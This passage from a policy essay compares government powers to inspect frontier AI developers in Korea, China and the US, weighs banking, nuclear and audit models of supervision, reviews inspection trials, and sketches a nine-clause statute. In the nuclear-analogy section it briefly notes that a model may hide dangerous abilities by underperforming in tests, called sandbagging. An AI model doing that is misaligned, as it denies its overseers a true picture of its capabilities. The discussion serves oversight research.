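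The Korean article goes further than the EU's inspection power in one respect, because it covers both product labelling and the safety of the most heavily trained systems. Officials would therefore not have to choose between two sets of powers, as the AI Office does.

Korean companies disliked the AI Basic Act's fact-finding investigation clause from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described it as one of the law's most controversial provisions and warned that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. According to Asia Business Daily, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October 2025 that small companies felt "significant pressure" over investigators' visits and that the ministry was considering a grace period. The government then softened the law through its detailed rules, a process that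 *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, calls recalibration.

Officials have broad investigative power but plan to use it rarely. Just before the law took effect, the ministry said it would carry out these investigations only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the country, according to Digital Today. It also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. This restraint makes sense for a small start-up that failed to label an image. For frontier models, it defeats much of the purpose of the power, because an investigation that starts only after serious harm is too late to prevent it.

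The penalties are also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists comparatively low penalties among the main differences from EU law. The fines apply to failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative and ignoring an order to correct a violation, but they do not expressly apply to refusing an inspector entry.

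### China's duty to cooperate

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. Under Article 19, companies must cooperate when officials inspect their services. If asked, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary" technical and data support, a requirement broad enough to cover running tests on a model and with no obvious upper limit. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

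The Measures do not spell out a right to enter offices, but Chinese police regulations from 2018 let officers enter the business premises and machine rooms of internet companies, question the people in charge of security, and copy relevant information.

Officials have used this kind of access, mostly to control what chatbots say. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was testing companies' models before approving them for public use. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a team of officials carried out the audit in its conference room. The company failed the first time and was not clearly told why, and the process took months.

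This is probably the clearest case so far of a government routinely inspecting AI models at developers' offices. It works because companies need approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and the heaviest penalty is suspension of the service. The Measures exclude research that is not open to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model used only inside a company, which may also be true of the rules in Europe. Democratic governments could copy the approval process, but they would need much tighter limits on its purpose, because inspectors with an open-ended right to technical help could use it to examine a model's political output as easily as its knowledge of weapons.

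### The four demands in California, New York and South Korea

In this version of the test case, the testers feared a catastrophic risk, and the developer has its head office in San Francisco and smaller offices in New York and Seoul.

Neither American state's AI law would let officials enter unannounced. The penalties are civil, so officials could not easily get a criminal search warrant unless they suspected some other offence. Korean officials could enter the company's Seoul office after a complaint. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires them to give seven days' written notice, but they can skip it if they fear that the company will destroy evidence. The company's main punishment for refusing might be bad publicity.

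California's attorney general has the strongest position for interviews. The state's general Government Code lets heads of state departments subpoena witnesses and documents when investigating matters within their jurisdiction, and a court can enforce the subpoena. The testers probably live within reach of a California court, an advantage no British or European regulator can count on. New York's attorney general can also subpoena witnesses when investigating repeated illegal conduct, but would need a California court's help to compel a tester who lived there. In both states a witness can bring a lawyer, and the company often offers to pay for one. Korean officials could ask staff in Seoul for an explanation, with a lawyer present if the company wished, but those staff might know little about the decision.

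The same subpoenas would cover the messages and test records. California's attorney general would have a good reason to issue one, because the release might have broken the company's own framework. The main risk is delay. A company that objects can make the state go to court, and SB 53 does not require it to preserve ordinary messages in the meantime, so the attorney general should first send a written order to preserve them. DIGIT could ask the company's registered contact for the records, but the Act does not clearly require an answer. Officials in Seoul could demand materials related to the suspected violation, but they would face the same doubts as the EU's inspectors about records on American servers.

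None of the three could confidently insist on testing the model. A subpoena in California can cover "tangible things", but saved weights fit that phrase badly, and nothing in SB 53 requires the company to run the model for the state's experts. Korean officials can examine "items" on the premises, but weights fit that word badly too, and they would probably be in another country. Even if the company agreed to a test, California would still have to find people able to carry it out, because its Office of Emergency Services specialises in earthquakes and wildfires.

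## Proposals for supervising AI developers, and the objections

No existing law clearly meets all four demands of the AI test case. British nuclear law is strong on interviews, American banking law on records and the EU's AI Act on testing models, but an AI regulator would need strong powers in all three areas. Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, developers have proposed fuller systems. They mostly agree that somebody outside the company should see its private records, but disagree about who that should be and whether that person should be able to stop a release.

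### Supervision on the banking model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Only companies that accepted supervision could legally train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. Supervisors would receive regular reports, and could interview employees at all levels and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

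The main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, so officials should learn about the industry first and keep the power to act. This gives officials a lot of discretion, which Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), accepts only where no other kind of regulation would work, the aim outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because the American transparency laws are too new for anyone to say they have failed.

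Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* uses bank supervision to show in more detail how such a supervisor might work. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors data at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, and examiners occasionally investigate particular subjects in depth. An AI supervisor could similarly combine regular data collection with occasional deep investigations, such as trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. Bennett favors continuous attention because developers concentrate their tests around releases, while the worst dangers may come from models that they use internally between releases.

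Bennett considers permanent on-site inspectors mostly unnecessary at AI companies. The American nuclear regulator began placing such inspectors at plants in a 1974 trial, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and one of the American bank agencies stations staff at banks, but British bank supervisors tend to work without them. For security, Bennett would make an exception for tests that need access to a model's weights and hold those tests at the company's offices.

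That is probably right for documents, but it undervalues informal contact. A supervisor who is never in the building will miss complaints that staff make only in the corridors, as at one of the Dutch banks. A reasonable compromise would be a private office at each developer where different inspectors would work for a few days a month.

### Company-wide rules and outside audits

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers as companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research and development. They leave open what the law should require of these companies, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

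They object to model-based rules for three reasons. First, such rules can miss capable models. OpenAI's small o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power for California's vetoed SB 1047 to have covered it. Second, a rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. Third, some risks have little to do with any one model, such as a developer quietly abolishing an internal safety committee.

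A company-wide rule would spare inspectors arguments about whether a test version is a "model" or was ever on the market. The obvious way to evade it is to split spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that the attempt would be easy to notice in such a small industry. They have no good answer for dangerous models from companies far below the spending threshold.

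Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because governments struggle to match the industry's salaries. They recommend their level 1 audit for frontier AI generally and the deeper level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. They also want a government-backed body to audit the auditors.

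Other proposals give industry a larger role. RAND, an American research organisation, describes four arrangements for AI security, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with government help. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded regulator like those in American finance, with a board that includes the developers. The regulator could pay market wages and borrow technical staff from the companies.

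OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan, published on 2 June, which would require annual independent audits and a government test before release. But the testers could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline, so an understaffed government testing institute would have little effect. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. If a company's managers overruled a warning from their own tester, only Anthropic's plan would let the government overrule the managers.

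### Testing the banking and nuclear analogies

| | Banks | Nuclear plants | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required | Required | None in the US or Britain that a regulator could revoke |
| Number under the closest American supervision | 8 holding companies | 54 plants | 3 to 6 potential candidates |
| Signs of danger | Losses and withdrawals | Leaks, corrosion, radiation | Test results, messages and model behaviour |
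| Settled measures of risk | Several | Several | Few |
| Pool of inspectors | Established profession | Established profession | Small, and in demand at the developers |
| Location | Local licence and offices | Fixed site | Mostly the US and China |

Bennett made the counts in the table. Wills's proposed ban on unsupervised training would supply the missing licence. A threat to hold back a new model would also be more credible than a threat to close a bank.

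The small number of companies makes close supervision affordable. If an AI supervisor gave each of five developers a team the size of the Federal Reserve's 2014 teams, it would need 75 to 100 people, about twice as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. But the number of companies could grow as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Inspectors would also have few companies to compare, so they might mistake a shared habit for good practice.

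The analogy with nuclear inspection is weakest on the visibility of hazards. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant left physical traces, though inspectors misread them. A model's dangerous ability can stay hidden until somebody tests for it the right way, and a model may perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. AI inspectors would therefore depend more than nuclear inspectors on what the company's own testers had noticed.

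Nuclear regulators can use estimates of how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, and banks estimate how much they might lose over a given period. Frontier AI has no equally accepted measure. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision. That is only partly convincing, because an official who delays a model without an agreed measure of danger will find the decision hard to defend in court. Khan sees the same gap in OpenAI's plan, which relies on measuring loss of control and AI's ability to speed up its own development. Until there is an agreed measure, inspectors could check simpler things, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and who objected to the results.

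Hiring experts is less of an obstacle than it looks. Wills argues that governments can attract them by offering public service and real authority, and Britain's AI Security Institute has had some success. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, though some of those staff might not want to become enforcers.

The foreign location of AI companies is a much bigger obstacle for other countries' regulators than for American ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that British law must cover foreign companies, and expresses hope for a "London Effect", in which British rules influence behaviour elsewhere. This could work for testing standards, which a company can follow in California, but it would not get a British inspector into its offices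 there. A paper from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that the global nature of frontier development creates structural obstacles to regulating it. These obstacles are less severe for the United States, which could inspect several of the leading companies without anyone else's consent.

### Objections and replies

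Inspectors could leak secrets or become targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues would keep the model weights on the company's premises and divide sensitive material between auditors. They describe a trial in which Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used software that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

These precautions protect weights better than ideas, because an inspector can remember a clever training method. Bennett expects supervisors to have little interest in training algorithms, so a statute could exclude the algorithms from inspection in most cases. At least two AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An inspector who found weak security might therefore reduce the overall risk of theft.

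Political misuse is the hardest danger to prevent through careful drafting of the law. In August, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It did so without an inspection statute. A president with the right to read developers' messages and examine their unreleased models could also use it to punish a critic or press for changes to a chatbot's political answers.

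The usual reply is to limit the regulator's purpose, publish its criteria and let courts review its decisions. Khan points out that American agencies must normally consult the public and give reasons before changing binding rules. These limits restrain a careless government better than a determined one. But without a statute, the informal pressure would continue, and companies would have no published criteria to cite in court.

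Politicians can also weaken an inspectorate. Nilsen reported for CNN, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that the NRC proposed cutting inspection hours as part of a reorganisation to carry out the president's executive orders.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests, has two main causes. Some officials hope for a job at a company they supervise, and others spend so much time there that they adopt its outlook. Wills's remedies, as Bennett quotes them, include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. In AI, an engineer who accepted the waiting period would give up a large salary and might return with outdated skills.

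An industry-funded regulator could pay better, but the staff it borrowed would be writing audit rules for their own employers. American aviation illustrates the risk of such a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

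Supervision may also make staff guarded. Finance companies forbid employees to discuss work on private messaging services, but Bennett concedes that two people can still talk privately. If testers stop writing down their doubts, their own managers will miss the warning too. Bennett replies that companies have reason to be open because a supervisor who suspects concealment will investigate more deeply, but this does little for a nervous employee. A rule that a recorded disagreement is never a breach in itself would offer better protection. The Boeing surveys also suggest that some employees already keep quiet because they fear their managers, and a private interview might help them.

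The cost to the government should be manageable. If 100 supervisors cost $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $50 million a year. Five companies at Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would spend at least $5 billion on research and development, so a 1 percent levy would cover it. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million a year. Newcomers have a stronger complaint than the largest companies, because audits and tests would be what Khan calls a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering frontier AI development. Charging companies in proportion to their spending would help.

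The last common objection is that inspections produce only paperwork. Bank supervisors mainly assess whether a company manages its risks well, and Silicon Valley Bank accumulated supervisors' findings without fixing the problems. Khan notes that the audits in OpenAI's plan would check compliance with the company's own framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that no law or proposal requires safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. That first criticism seems harsh on Anthropic's plan, which would at least stop a model that failed its tests, but it is fair to most of the others.

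The best reply is to make inspectors check the facts behind the documents by rerunning some tests and questioning the people who did the work. Researchers have studied whether such checks change behaviour, though in very different industries.

### Trials in American workplaces and Indian factories

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

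*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* compared randomly inspected workplaces with others of the same type in the same industry and region, because the researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the random draw. The comparison group was therefore not random, and for that reason a US Department of Labor review rated the paper's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

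The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery and covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 3 percent at workplaces the lottery chose and by 4 percent at those inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

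The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported a more favourable result, with each inspection leading to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over the next five years. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery also had an inspection within three years, which may explain part of the difference and makes the 4 percent figure conservative. The agency could also have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

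Workplace inspections therefore probably do some good, whereas the studies of English hospitals mostly found little effect. One possible reason is that a missing guard on a machine is easier to see and cheaper to fix than poor hospital leadership. Poor judgement about when to release a model is more like the leadership problem. There are also too few AI developers to run a similar trial on them.

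These trials still show that inspections need not ruin the companies inspected, although none involved inspectors who could delay a product. An AI regulator could also choose at random which of a company's test results to check. This would make it harder to target a political enemy, and would let researchers see whether checking made later results more accurate.

The Indian trial is about who pays the inspector. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The state accredited the auditors, restricted their consultancy work and could strike off inaccurate ones, according to UNEP, the United Nations environment agency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors still systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was usually higher.

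The experiment put about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a common pool. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that the auditors earned 45,000 rupees per audit and that other inspectors rechecked 20 percent of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, according to 3ie, which funded the evaluation. The plants also reduced their pollution. Gujarat later adopted the main changes in its own rules.

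This is a serious warning for Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors from 2028. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor could still favor a developer in the hope of winning next year's contract. The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Checking was also easier there, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. A second team could rerun an AI test on a saved model, but would find it much harder to verify an auditor's opinion that senior managers listen to their testers.

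### A sketch of a statute

The following nine clauses would give an AI regulator the powers it needs in the test case. Clauses 2 to 5 cover the four demands, and the others make those demands enforceable.

1. Registration. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI, counting its affiliates, must register before it trains, uses or sells frontier models in the country. It must name a senior person there who will produce records from anywhere in the group. The threshold is Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and registration follows the Care Quality Commission's model. A smaller company with a dangerous model would escape, and a foreign one could leave the market.

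2. Entry. Inspectors visit each company unannounced at least four times a year, on dates that a lottery picks, and may also come after a tip-off. Staff may not warn colleagues that they have arrived. If the company refuses entry, a judge can issue a warrant the same day without hearing from it. The minimum resembles the one in old American banking law, the ban on warnings comes from the NRC, and the warrant follows *Barlow's*. Evidence held abroad remains out of reach unless clause 4 produces it.

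3. Interviews. Anyone who has worked on a model in the past three years must answer questions in private. Witnesses may bring their own lawyer but not the company's, and prosecutors may not use the answers against them. An employer who punishes a witness commits an offence. Britain's nuclear law provides most of this. Some witnesses will still be guarded, since colleagues in a small team can often guess who talked.

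4. Records. When inspectors ask, the company must preserve and hand over messages, test logs and board papers, wherever it stores them. Giving privileged papers to the regulator does not waive the privilege against anyone else. The duty to preserve comes from Article 75a of the EU's AI Act, the reach from English care law and the privilege rule from American banking law. None of these can recover a conversation that nobody wrote down.

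5. Model access. The company keeps a copy of every version its staff tested before a release, for two years. Inspectors may run their own tests on it with the same access as staff, at the company's premises and without the company watching. They may not remove the weights. The EU's 2026 regulation on model evaluations is the main source. An inspector could still leak what the tests revealed.

6. Outside experts. The regulator chooses them, pays them from a levy on the companies and has a second team recheck a random fifth of their results. This combines Britain's skilled persons with the Gujarat reforms. It only partly answers the worry about capture, because many of the experts will want to work for a developer one day.

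7. Deadlines and delays. If a serious finding is still open after 60 days, the regulator must either restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. It may hold back a release for 30 days, and only a court can extend this. The delay borrows from British nuclear inspectors' prohibition notices, and the threat of publication from American bank examiners. Without settled measures of risk, some delays will be mistakes, and an expensive mistake may make the regulator timid afterwards.

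8. Penalties. Blocking an inspection carries the same maximum fine as breaking the safety rules, plus a daily penalty based on turnover. Anyone who destroys records can go to prison. The first part follows the AI Act and the second British financial law. A rich company might still pay to keep a damaging document secret, and a foreign executive might never face a court.

9. Limits on the government. The regulator may use its powers only for a published list of severe risks, and may not pass what it learns to other officials for other purposes. Its director serves a fixed term, and it reports every inspection and every delayed release to the legislature, in confidence where necessary. The limit on purpose follows the *Deutsche Bahn* judgment. A government that appoints a loyal director could still abuse these powers, and one that dislikes inspections could cut the budget until the regulator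 managed only the four visits that the law requires.
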